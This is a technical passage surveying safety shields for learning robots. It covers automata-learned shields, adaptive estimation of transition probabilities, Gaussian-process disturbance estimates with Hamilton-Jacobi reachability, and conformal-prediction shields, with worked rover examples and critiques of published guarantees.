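Dynamic shielding fails if the same action can have different outcomes for no observable reason, as on a slippery floor. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler and colleagues, 2022) uses an MDP instead. The agent first explores an unknown environment and records what happens, and the IOAlergia algorithm infers an MDP from the records. The team uses this MDP to build a probabilistic shield with a time limit of a fixed number of steps. The agent then explores under this shield, and the new records produce a better MDP and a new shield for the next round.

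IOAlergia merges states much as RPNI does, but it compares how often each output occurs. Suppose an output followed an action k₁ times out of n₁ in one state and k₂ times out of n₂ in another. In the usual form of the test, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the states count as compatible if

|k₁/n₁ − k₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The parameter ε controls how readily the algorithm merges states, and a common value is 0.05. The algorithm keeps two states separate only if there is strong evidence that they differ. Suppose the rover crosses two ramps 100 times each, and falls 20 times from one and never from the other. The fall rates differ by 0.20, which is below the limit of 0.27, so the algorithm merges the ramps if nothing else distinguishes them. The merged state has a 10% risk of falling. A shield that allows up to 15% risk then permits the dangerous ramp, and one that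 allows up to 5% blocks the safe ramp. Separating a ramp with a 1% risk from one with no risk would take about 74,000 crossings of each.

von Berg and Aichernig observed the same weakness in a small test. They simulated a faulty car alarm that fails to register a closing door in 10% of cases when the car is locked, and they gave IOAlergia 200 records of 10 to 20 steps each. The learned model had one state too few. They describe such aggressive merging as a known problem when data are scarce.

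Tappler and colleagues treat untried actions differently during and after training. During training, an untried action leads back to the same state in the model. If that state is safe, repeating the action until the time limit does no harm in the model, so the computed risk is zero and the agent may explore the action, as in dynamic shielding. After training, an untried action leads to an unsafe state with no exit, so the shield treats the action as certain to fail. On a robot, the optimistic setting would suit supervised tests with a soft obstacle, and the pessimistic one would suit unsupervised work.

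The evaluation used simulated gridworlds with slippery ground. The learned shields prevented many violations as the models improved, but the results were mixed, and the method does not guarantee absolute safety. The agent has no useful shield in the first round, and later shields depend on what it happened to record.

IOAlergia has to learn the states as well as the transition probabilities. If the engineer already knows which transitions are possible, a method only has to learn their probabilities. The next section describes such a method, by Brorholt and colleagues.

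### Coarse symbols, noise and hidden state

Automata learning needs a finite set of symbols, but most of a robot's measurements are continuous. Suppose the rover's records label every speed above 0.8 m/s "fast". If the rover starts braking at 2.0 m/s² when it is 0.30 m from a wall, it stops in time from 0.9 m/s but hits the wall from 1.1 m/s. Both speeds are recorded as "fast", so the same input has different outcomes, which RPNI cannot represent.

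Ayoughi and colleagues choose the categories automatically. They train decision trees to predict the system's state from its measurements and use the trees' split points as boundaries. In a network intrusion detector, this divided the number of data flows into three ranges, with boundaries at 454 and 3,500. They also tested an industrial autopilot benchmark. On average, the learned models had 49% fewer states and transitions and 42% higher accuracy than models based on experts' categories. If a model predicts new runs poorly, the method collects more data and starts again. They used RPNI to check requirements rather than to build a shield, but a shield could use the same categories.

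Sensors make errors even when the categories are good. A single false "hit" can lead a dynamic shield to block a safe action in that state and in every state merged with it. A missed "hit" can leave a dangerous action available. If the same inputs later produce the correct output, the records contradict each other and RPNI cannot find a model consistent with both.

One remedy is to treat rare outputs as errors. Von Berg and Aichernig sketch an algorithm that assumes a certain error rate, accepts merges whose contradictions are plausible at that rate, and then deletes all but the most frequent output for each input. For the faulty car alarm, it learned a perfect model of an alarm without the fault. This helps recover the intended design, but a shield must account for rare failures. If the rover's brakes failed once in a hundred stops, the algorithm could delete that failure as noise.

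In *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) store the observations separately from the learned model, so the algorithm can revise them when a contradiction appears. The algorithm can keep either the most frequent output, which suits random noise, or the most recent one, which suits a system that has changed. They tested the approach on 36 models of real systems with simulated noise. It found the correct model in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the standard method, which repeats each test and takes a majority vote. Both methods are active and may repeat a test many times, which a robot cannot do if the test ends in a collision.

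Random noise is also easier to handle than errors that follow a pattern. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) found that, when errors were random, the learned automaton was very often closer to the true system than the noisy observations were. The algorithm was not robust when another automaton generated the errors, which gave them a pattern. Many errors on a robot follow a pattern. For example, a range sensor may always read too far in bright sunlight, and play in the gears affects a movement only after a change of direction.

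Hidden state causes similar contradictions. If the rover's records omit whether the floor is damp, they will show the same commands sometimes stopping it before the wall and sometimes not. An automaton can represent a hidden condition if earlier outputs reveal it. For example, the rover could test its brakes at the start of each run and record "strong" or "weak" as an event, so that RPNI could separate the two cases. Without such a test, the records don't distinguish a damp floor from a dry one until the rover brakes in front of the wall.

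### Drift

The argument for safety in the limit depends on the system staying the same while the records accumulate. If the brakes wear, new records of failures contradict old records of successful stops. Keeping the most frequent outcome would leave the automaton predicting successful stops until the failures outnumber the successes. Keeping the most recent outcome would update the automaton at once, but a single lucky stop could then erase the record of an earlier collision.

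A more cautious shield can treat both outcomes as possible and let the environment choose between them in the safety game. A single recorded collision then blocks the action, regardless of earlier or later outcomes. The shield can't unblock the action by itself after a false alarm or a repair, so the engineer has to remove outdated records after maintenance. A model monitor can show when the old records no longer fit, but the new model still needs enough data from the changed robot.

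### Later work and the lack of hardware tests

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) criticize shields based on learned models because they usually regain strong guarantees only once the model has converged, and may have no workable strategy before then. Their own shield starts with explicit logical assumptions and changes them when an observation contradicts them.

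Their example is a mine with a pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the system pauses normal operation, and a learning program weakens the assumption to fit what happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether a controller can still satisfy all the requirements. If none can, the program weakens the requirements too. The engineer can read exactly what changed, which is harder with a merged automaton. On a robot, however, someone would have to decide in advance which rules the program may never weaken, such as the ban on hitting the wall. The team tested the method on the simulated mine and on the Atari game Seaquest.

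No one appears to have published a physical-robot test of a shield built by automata learning. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) learns a probabilistic automaton from robot trajectories, but uses it to structure the robot's policy, not to block actions. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a different kind of learned model to adapt a shield to hidden changes in a robot's dynamics, but reports only simulated experiments and leaves physical robots to future work.

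## Re-estimating transition probabilities during operation

Engineers often know a robot's states and possible transitions but not the transition probabilities. For instance, the rover on the narrow ramp can cross or fall off, but nobody knows how often it falls. In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues published a method for this case that starts without data and rebuilds the shield as experience accumulates.

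### Counting, estimating and rebuilding

The algorithm counts how often each possible transition occurs, starting from zero. Every u episodes (1,000 by default), it estimates the transition probabilities from these counts and computes a new shield. Meanwhile, the policy learns from the same steps through Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps a table of the long-term reward expected from each action in each state.

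The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next h steps with at least 95% probability. The lookahead h is 100 steps by default. Like Galesloot and colleagues' shield, this one ignores risks already taken and allows the least risky actions if none meets the threshold. In this shield, those are the actions whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

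### Three ways to estimate a probability

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators. Suppose the rover has crossed the ramp 100 times and fallen twice.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimator gives a single number,

(k + w − 1) / (N + m(w − 1)),

where k is the number of falls, N the number of crossings, m the number of possible outcomes and w a weight that pulls the estimate towards equal probabilities. With the paper's weight of 10, the estimated risk is 11/118, or 9.3%. The pull fades as the data grow.

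The probably approximately correct (PAC) estimator extends a point estimate on either side by the Hoeffding margin introduced earlier,

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ),

where δ_T is the accepted chance of error for one transition. The paper allows a total error of 0.1. Divided among 1,000 transitions, this gives δ_T = 0.0001 and η = 0.22, so the upper limit on the risk is about 24% if the interval is centred on the observed 2%.

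Brorholt and colleagues print this formula without the square root. For 99 crossings, that would make η only 0.05 and the upper limit 7%, a precision that actually requires about 1,980 crossings. The square root belongs in the formula and appears both in Galesloot and colleagues' paper and in the source of the three estimators, *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022). The omission may be a typing error, but intervals computed from the printed formula would carry no guarantee.

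The third estimator, linearly updating intervals (LUI), starts with an interval from almost 0 to almost 1 and treats it as if it rested on a few earlier observations. Each bound then moves towards the data:

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N).

The strength n is 10 if the observed frequencies lie inside the current intervals. If they don't, n is 5, so the new data count for more. After the 100 crossings, the interval runs from 1.8% to 10.9%.

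LUI gives narrower intervals than PAC but doesn't guarantee that they contain the true value. Their width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, faster than the random error in an observed frequency, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the rover falls in 10% of 10,000 crossings, the LUI interval is about 0.1 percentage points wide, but the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.3 points. If the shield is rebuilt repeatedly, keeping the PAC guarantee requires either the confidence sequences described earlier or a smaller error allowance at each update.

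All three estimates converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action. A shield may prevent it from doing so.

### Robust and optimistic shields

If the risk of an action is estimated as an interval, a shield can use either bound. Suppose the risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the maximum allowed risk is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and allows it.

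Under the robust reading, the shield can permanently block a safe action that has never been tried. If the rover has never crossed the ramp, the upper limit on the risk of crossing is close to 100%. The shield blocks the ramp as long as a better-known route exists, so the rover collects no data about the ramp and the upper limit never falls. The upper limit alone does not distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried.

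Brorholt and colleagues respond by letting the agent explore outside the shield. At each step, with 5% probability, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield permitted one route. In two of the five test environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

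### What unshielded exploration costs on hardware

A bad random action in a simulator only requires a restart, but on the physical rover it can cause a collision. The rover makes ten decisions per second. If 5% of them were random, it would take a random action every two seconds on average, and half of those actions would be "forward". If the rover starts braking from 1.0 m/s with exactly the 0.25 m that the nominal model requires, each of the five braking steps has a 2.5% chance of becoming a forward step, and any such step causes a collision. The rover would therefore hit the wall in about 12% of these stops, at speeds between 0.2 and 0.63 m/s.

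The shield also provides little protection at the start of training. While the table is empty, every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly applies its rule of allowing the least risky ones. At 30 seconds per episode, the rover would drive for more than eight hours before the first update.

As with a learned automaton, an engineer can reduce both drawbacks by keeping the worst-case shield for the wall and choosing randomly only among the actions it allows. Exploration could then still correct the estimates of risks such as getting stuck or losing time.

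A robot can also learn about a dangerous action from a harmless one. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, compare this to a tightrope walker practising about a metre off the ground. Their algorithm starts with a set of actions known to be safe and a bound on how much the outcomes of any two actions can differ. It follows a promising route only once it can show that the route is safe, and otherwise gathers data on similar actions inside the safe set. The rover could practise on a ramp 2 cm high. If 1,000 crossings give an upper bound of 0.37% on its risk of going over the edge, and the engineer can justify assuming that the risk differs by at most 0.5 percentage points between the ramps, the risk on the high ramp is at most 0.87%.

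Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent takes no dangerous action during the entire run. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the risk of each step. They also point out that no method can guarantee the safety of its first steps without some prior knowledge. They tested their method on two small simulated MDPs.

Known relationships between probabilities can also narrow the interval for an untried action. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker write each probability as a formula with shared unknown parameters. Suppose the risk of falling is θ on a gentle ramp and 3θ on a steep one. If data show that θ is at most 0.37%, the risk on the steep ramp is at most about 1.1%, even if the robot has never crossed it. In one of their simulated benchmarks, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels whose unknown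 reliabilities affect every position. From 100,000 runs, ordinary intervals placed the optimal policy's chance of success between 0 and 0.797. Using the shared parameters narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515, and the computation took 115 s instead of 92 s.

If no parameter values fit all the intervals, the assumed formulas are probably wrong. This check can miss errors, such as a wrong factor of 3 when only the gentle ramp has data. Schnitzer and colleagues compute policies rather than shields, but a shield could use the same intervals.

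A cautious policy can also protect the robot during exploration. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the robot has a cautious policy from a simulator or earlier data, and a budget for safety costs. Before each exploratory action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the further cost if the cautious policy takes over after that action. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The team proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, and also tested the method on hardware. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe on the real robot and that the learned model's error bounds are correct. The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so individual collisions are still possible.

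### Five simulated environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations of their algorithm and its baselines, repeating each run 100 times. The five environments had between 202 and 2,000 states:

- In "aircraft", a plane must keep its vertical distance from another that changes altitude at random.
- In "antlion", an ant has to get past a predator and is more likely to slip towards it the closer it comes.
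- "Sinkholes" has several goals and several holes on slippery ground.
- In "crossroads", the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One is safe, and the other pays more but can end in an unsafe state.
- In "gravity", the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in.

The baselines were an agent without a shield and one whose shield used the true probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as the true-probability shield, despite the 5% of random actions. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, even though it received a penalty for every violation. In "gravity", its final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 4.5% under the true-probability shield.

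The team used a model checker to calculate the exact probability of an unsafe episode under the final policies, so these figures contain no sampling error from test runs. The lookahead had a large effect in two environments. The table shows averages over the 100 repetitions for a robust shield with LUI estimates.

| Lookahead (steps) | 6 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads, unsafe episodes | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
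| Crossroads, reward | 9.57 | 9.57 | 9.57 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| Gravity, unsafe episodes | 47.1% | 21.5% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Gravity, reward | 24.61 | 22.16 | 13.55 | 8.27 | 1.24 |

In "crossroads", the agent can avoid the danger only at the junction. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield estimated the risk there at below 5%, so it allowed the dangerous road. The danger must lie mostly near the road's end, because a 40.1% risk spread evenly over 100 steps would have passed 5% after about 10. Better probability estimates would not have helped, since the harm occurred beyond the shield's lookahead.

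The lookahead therefore has to extend from the last decision that could avoid the harm to the harm itself. For the rover and its wall, this takes less than a second, or fewer than ten steps. If the rover has to decide at a corridor entrance whether its battery will last to the other end, the lookahead may need thousands of steps. A longer lookahead also makes the same 5% limit stricter, because the limit then covers the risk of more steps. In "gravity", the longer lookahead removed most of the unsafe episodes and almost all of the reward.

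### Why robust shields were not always safer

No update interval was best everywhere.

| Episodes between updates | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, unsafe episodes | 12.9% | 10.5% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Antlion, unsafe episodes | 9.7% | 11.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Gravity, unsafe episodes | 0.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| Gravity, reward | −2.32 | 2.95 | 8.27 | 11.02 | 12.92 |

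More frequent updates made the final policy less safe in "aircraft". In "gravity", they made it safer but nearly useless. All the "aircraft" figures exceed the 5% limit. The "aircraft" shield mostly used its fallback rule, because learning the other plane's random movements takes a lot of data.

In the same environment, robust shields did not produce safer policies than optimistic ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and gathers data on it. The intervals for that route narrow, so it looks safer than the alternatives, and the robust shield then keeps the agent on it.

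The rover could make the same mistake with two ramps. Suppose it has fallen on 40 of 500 crossings of ramp A and on none of 10 crossings of ramp B. The LUI intervals are 7.8–9.8% for A and 0–33% for B. Neither upper limit is below 5%, so the robust shield allows A, the ramp whose upper limit is lower. An optimistic shield compares the lower limits, so it blocks A and allows B. The optimistic shield is safer if B's true risk is 1%, but if the risk is 30%, the rover will only learn this by falling.

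The same mechanism could explain the effect of early updates in "aircraft". After 250 episodes, the agent has tried fewer alternatives than after 2,000, so the first shield is more likely to keep it on a poor route. The paper does not test this explanation. It suggests starting with an optimistic shield and tightening the threshold over time.

### Rebuilding the state space as well

Brorholt and colleagues assume the true probabilities stay fixed. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues had earlier designed a method for changing environments in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020). Their shield overrides traffic lights, and its state consists of the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's next command. To keep the model finite, it counts each queue only up to a cap. At every update, the algorithm raises any cap that a recent queue has exceeded, re-estimates the probabilities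 and computes a new shield.

This shield minimizes an average penalty for uneven queues and for each intervention. It does not limit the probability of an unsafe event, so the results concern how well a shield adapts, not how safe it is.

In a traffic simulator, the team shifted 65% of the arriving cars to one road of a junction after 500 seconds. They updated the shield every 500 seconds, after an initial 1,000 seconds. Long queues built up under the ordinary controller, which changed the lights every 20 seconds. Shields reduced total waiting time by orders of magnitude, both at this junction and at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki after a highway closure.

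When interventions carried a high penalty, the shield rarely acted at first. The caps on queue length all started at three cars, so the model treated a queue of 12 the same as a queue of 3 and underestimated the benefit of intervening. The shield became effective only after several updates had raised the caps. A robot can have the same problem if its model stops at the largest load or steepest slope the engineer expected, and re-estimating the probabilities won't correct it because the model's states are too coarse.

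Computing a shield took 0.22 s with caps of 10 cars and 15.5 s with caps of 30. An earlier method that treated the controller as an opponent took over ten minutes with caps of 9. A robot could therefore rebuild a small shield in the background within a few control periods, but a large one would take much longer.

### How fast to forget

If the ramp wears smooth, data from old crossings make it look safer than it is. Hoeffding's inequality does not bound this error, because it requires samples from a fixed distribution. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), a survey, notes that LUI has no formal guarantee of correctness, although in experiments it adapts well to changes.

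Pranger and colleagues multiply the old counts for an action by a factor λ each time the agent takes it, then add the new observation. In the long run, the latest observation has a weight of 1 − λ, or 70% at the λ = 0.3 they mostly used. Other values made little difference to waiting times. Such a short memory would be useless for rare accidents, because one fall would raise the rover's estimated risk to at least 70%, and three successful crossings would then reduce it to about 2%. A memory of roughly 1,000 crossings requires λ = 0.999.

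Suilen and colleagues instead cap the strength n, so that old data never count for more than a fixed number of observations. In a simulated chain of 30 states, they swapped the transition probabilities partway through learning. LUI was the only method tested that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap.

Suppose the rover has fallen in 20 of 1,000 crossings, and then falls in 10 of the next 100 because the ramp has worn. Without a cap on the weight of old data, the upper LUI bound rises only from 3.0% to 3.6%, and a shield with a 5% limit still allows the ramp. If the old data count as at most 100 crossings, the bound rises to 6.5% and the shield blocks the ramp.

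Forgetting also limits how low a risk the shield can establish. If a robot keeps data from only 100 crossings, the upper confidence limit can never fall below the 3.6% calculated earlier, so the robot cannot show that a risk is below 1%. The engineer has to choose a memory long enough to verify the tolerated risk but short enough to keep up with the expected rate of change. For rare, severe accidents, there may be no length that does both.

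Pranger and colleagues' method reduces the weight of old counts for an action only when the agent takes that action again. The data for a rarely used emergency manoeuvre therefore keep their full weight for months, even though the robot may have changed. It would be safer to widen the intervals around these probability estimates as time passes.

### When to update and when to switch

Updating on a fixed schedule is simple, but it wastes computation when little has changed and responds late to large changes. Suilen et al. and Schnitzer et al. recompute their models whenever the count for some action or transition has doubled. Each doubling narrows a Hoeffding interval by about 29%, so each update uses enough new data to be worthwhile. However, after 1,000 crossings of the ramp, the rover would need another 1,000 before the ramp's count triggered an update, which is far too slow if the ramp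 has just become slippery.

To detect sudden changes, Pranger and colleagues suggest CUSUM, a standard test that adds up recent deviations from the expected average and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. They propose applying it to the average queue in each lane, because individual transitions provide too little data. A robot could use the alarm to trigger an update before the next scheduled one. The shield should respond quickly to evidence of higher risk, but an update that allows more actions can wait for more data, because the delay only means that the shield keeps blocking some actions unnecessarily.

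The new shield must also take over at a safe moment. Brorholt and colleagues switch shields between episodes. Pranger and colleagues deploy each new shield immediately, which is reasonable for traffic lights because either setting is acceptable for a few more seconds. But if the rover is halfway up the ramp when a new shield classifies ramps as too dangerous, there may be no action left that meets the limit, and turning round could be riskier than driving on.

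Switching shields between runs, as with a learned automaton, avoids this problem. If an alarm shows that the old shield is unsafe, waiting until the task ends may be too risky. The rover should then use a fallback suited to its position, such as finishing the crossing slowly, and switch shields once it has stopped on level ground.

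## Re-estimating disturbances and physical parameters during operation

Counting outcomes works when a robot's behaviour has only a few possible outcomes, such as crossing a ramp or falling off it. Friction, load and wind change a robot's motion by continuous amounts, so a safety filter has to estimate a force or a physical parameter instead. For the rover, the weakest braking deceleration determines the whole safe set, and updating the filter takes a single division. Most robots must estimate the new disturbance and then recompute the safe set. Until both steps are finished, the robot depends on the old filter, whose model may already be wrong.

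### Estimating the disturbance

Fisac and colleagues represent everything their model leaves out as an unknown disturbance d(x), which depends on the state x. The robot measures this disturbance by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the observed acceleration.

Each measurement applies to a single state. To fill in the rest, they use a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby states tend to have similar disturbances. For every state it gives an expected disturbance m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The disturbance set at x is then

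D(x) = [m(x) − zσ(x), m(x) + zσ(x)],

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. A Hamilton–Jacobi solver uses these intervals to compute the safe set.

Suppose the rover has braked often on one part of the floor, and the Gaussian process predicts a deceleration of 1.8 m/s² there with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The interval runs from 1.6 to 2.0 m/s². In a corner where the rover has rarely braked, the standard deviation might be 0.3 m/s². The lower end of the interval would fall to 1.2 m/s², and stopping from 1.0 m/s would take up to 0.42 m instead of 0.31 m.

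The 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that the intervals are right everywhere along the rover's path is generally lower. The result also assumes that the disturbance changes gradually. A sharp-edged puddle breaks that assumption, so measurements on the dry floor a few centimetres away can wrongly suggest good grip in the puddle.

### Checking the estimate between updates

Fisac and colleagues prove that the safety controller can keep the robot safe even if the intervals D(x) miss the true disturbance at some states. V(x) is the worst-case safety margin from x, and for any α ≥ 0, the states with V(x) ≥ α form a safe set within the full one. The controller can keep the robot in this set as long as D(x) contains the true disturbance everywhere on the set's boundary, where V(x) = α.

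For example, suppose the last 0.5 m of floor before the wall is damp, and the rover's model is correct only for the dry part. If the filter keeps a reserve of at least 0.5 m beyond the braking distance, the rover always stops before the damp floor, so the model's error there does no harm.

The robot still has to detect when its model is wrong. After each new measurement, Fisac and colleagues update m(x) and calculate the probability λ(x) that the true disturbance at the current state lies in the interval D(x) used to build the filter. Immediately after the safe set is updated, λ is 95% everywhere. If λ drops below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the robot is well inside the safe set.

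Suppose new measurements lower the rover's expected deceleration from 1.8 to 1.65 m/s², with the standard deviation still 0.1. The new value is still inside the interval of 1.6 to 2.0 m/s², but λ has fallen to about 68%, so the filter would already intervene if its threshold were 80%. A monitor like ModelPlex would intervene only after observing a transition that the model rules out.

This check is only local. With probability at least λ, the safety controller keeps V from falling at the current state, but this may not hold at the next state. The paper also describes a global check, which calculates the probability that D is right along the whole boundary of one of the smaller sets. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so the experiments used the local check.

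In one experiment, a quadrotor tracked a path close to the floor, starting with a cautious disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s². After 10 s it had enough data for a first Gaussian process, and about 2 s later it switched to the new safe set. This set was too permissive. The measured disturbances kept approaching the limits of the new intervals, and the check intervened several times to keep the quadrotor away from the floor. An update based on 20 s of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and low confidence caused no further interventions.

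In another test, the team switched on an unmodeled fan near the floor. They turned off the recomputation of the safe set to test the check on its own. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it, the quadrotor detected the airflow and stayed out of the affected region. These are individual flights, so they show that the check can work but do not establish a failure rate.

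### Recomputing the safe set faster

Two seconds is short enough for a quadrotor that moves only up and down, which has two state variables. More variables make the calculation much slower. Herbert and colleagues reduce the time by warm-starting, which means the solver starts from the previous value function instead of from the safety rule. If the disturbance has changed only a little, the old solution is close to the new one. They rely on earlier proofs that the result is either exact or conservative, so it may leave out safe states but does not add unsafe ones.

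For one four-variable part of the quadcopter model, warm-starting reduced the update time from 5,752 s to 659 s. Starting with a solution on a coarse grid reduced it further to 42 s. In a simulation of the full ten-variable model, with the other software running at the same time, an update took 3.3 minutes on average.

Waiting 3.3 minutes for a new filter is too long for a quadcopter in a gust. When a measurement falls outside the expected range, Herbert and colleagues immediately shrink the safe set to one of the smaller sets in which the old assumptions still hold, and the robot stays there until the new set is ready. In their two-variable simulation, a fan blew upwards from the ground, and the quadcopter at first stayed higher up. The update then showed that the wind pushed the quadcopter away from the ground, so it could safely fly low again. The warm-started update took 0.71 s, compared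 with 2.43 s from scratch, but most of the waiting time went into collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process, which warm-starting does not speed up.

Graphics processors have since made the calculation much faster for small models. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recompute a standard three-variable pursuit problem 112 times per second on a workstation, and 66 times per second on the kind of embedded board a robot can carry, using a somewhat coarser grid. They recompute a four-variable problem 61 times per second with 31 grid points per variable, but only 4.5 times per second with 51. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and for more than four they recommend splitting the model or learning an approximation. Their robots were simulated. For a robot with a small model, estimating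 the disturbance probably now takes longer than recomputing the safe set.

*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) starts from a neural network or a hand-written function that may be unsafe in places and refines it while the robot operates. The paper proves that the result is a valid safety certificate if the refinement converges, but the proof does not cover the period before convergence.

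Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, apply a similar idea to a robot that is still learning its task. They start from an approximate model, measure its local safety-relevant errors, and make the filter more conservative when those errors are larger. The policy can come from any off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, which suits a filter that keeps replacing the policy's actions because such algorithms can learn from actions they did not choose. A Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, learned this way in the real world with what they call minimal human intervention. This is direct evidence that the approach works on hardware, but the amount of human intervention is a different measure from the number of safety violations, because an operator who stops the robot just before a collision prevents a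 violation that the filter would have allowed.

### Inferring hidden parameters from recent motion

A Gaussian process learns how the disturbance varies from place to place. But a load the robot has picked up affects its motion everywhere, and a few numbers may describe that change. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues take this approach in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*.

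They first train a set of neural networks g₁, …, g_k on recordings made with many different masses, frictions and other parameters. During operation, these networks stay fixed, and the shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

ŝ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

where s is the current state and a the action. The weights b are the only part that changes. The robot fits them by least squares to its recent transitions, which is fast because it involves only a k-by-k matrix. The policy also receives the weights as an input, so it can adapt its driving to the same estimate.

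When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. It then computes

safety score = ν(ŝ) − 2LΓ.

Here ν measures safety, for example as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and L limits how fast ν can change with the state. Γ bounds the prediction error, and the factor of 2 covers errors in predicting both the robot and its surroundings. The shield picks at random among the best actions with a positive score. If no score is positive, it uses the highest-scoring action.

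### What conformal prediction assumes

The bound Γ comes from conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to bound the next one. With t past errors and an accepted miss rate δ, the basic method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. With δ = 2% and 99 errors, this is the 98th smallest. If the next error is exchangeable with the earlier ones, it exceeds the bound with probability at most 2%, by the same argument as for the rover's 99 recorded stops. This holds for any shape of error distribution.

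Exchangeability fails when conditions change, for example when the rover drives from a dry floor onto a damp one. Kwon and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the bound after each step. In its standard form, the method replaces δ with a working value δₜ and updates it by

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. After a miss, δₜ falls and the bound widens. After a success, the bound can narrow slightly.

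This keeps the long-run share of misses close to δ, even if conditions change, but it does not limit when they occur. At ten steps per second, the rover takes 250 steps in 25 s. If the prediction is wrong in all five steps of an emergency stop and right in the other 245, the rover may hit the wall even though the miss rate is 2%.

The paper's safety theorem assumes more, namely that the error stays within Γ with probability at least 1 − δ. The long-run share of steps that violate the safety rule is then at most

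δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε reflects how often the shield has no safe action to choose. If there always is one, the limit is δ. With δ = 2%, as in the experiments, the theorem would still allow one violating step every five seconds at the rover's control rate. This may be acceptable for a rule such as staying in a lane, but not for a collision.

The value of ε also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps, because errors build up over longer predictions. Suppose the rover is moving at 1.0 m/s, and a forward step would leave it 0.30 m from the wall. With Γ = 0.03 m and L = 1, the safety score is 0.24 m, so the shield allows the step. But braking at 1.6 m/s², the rover needs 0.31 m to stop. A robot with momentum would need a longer prediction, or a measure ν that includes the braking distance.

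### Results in simulation

The team tested two simulated robots on four tasks, including driving to a goal past obstacles and pushing an object. They varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7 during training. The final tests used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles.

The full method combined the shield with a training penalty for risky actions, and the two together helped more than either alone. It generally balanced reward and violations better than six existing algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true hidden parameters and the new method had to infer them. Some of the six kept violations low but earned much less reward.

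The detailed safety check ran in 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. These percentages are not intervention rates, because the check may approve the policy's proposed action. The method increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

Each result came from three training runs per method. The hidden parameters stayed constant within each episode, so the tests measured how well the method adapts to an unfamiliar robot, but not how it responds when the floor changes during an episode. The networks also needed a million recorded steps. At ten steps per second, a physical robot would need about 28 hours to record them, and the recordings would have to include the variations that matter. Kwon and colleagues list the need for prior data among the method's limitations.

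### A learned disturbance model on a humanoid

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, tested a filter with a learned disturbance model on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controls its joints and accepts commands for walking speed and turning rate. The filter changes only these commands, so it needs no model of the legs. Its simplified model is

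xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · uₖ + dₖ,

where x contains the robot's position and heading, u is the command and Δt the time step. The disturbance d covers everything the walking policy does differently from the command, including delays and stumbles.

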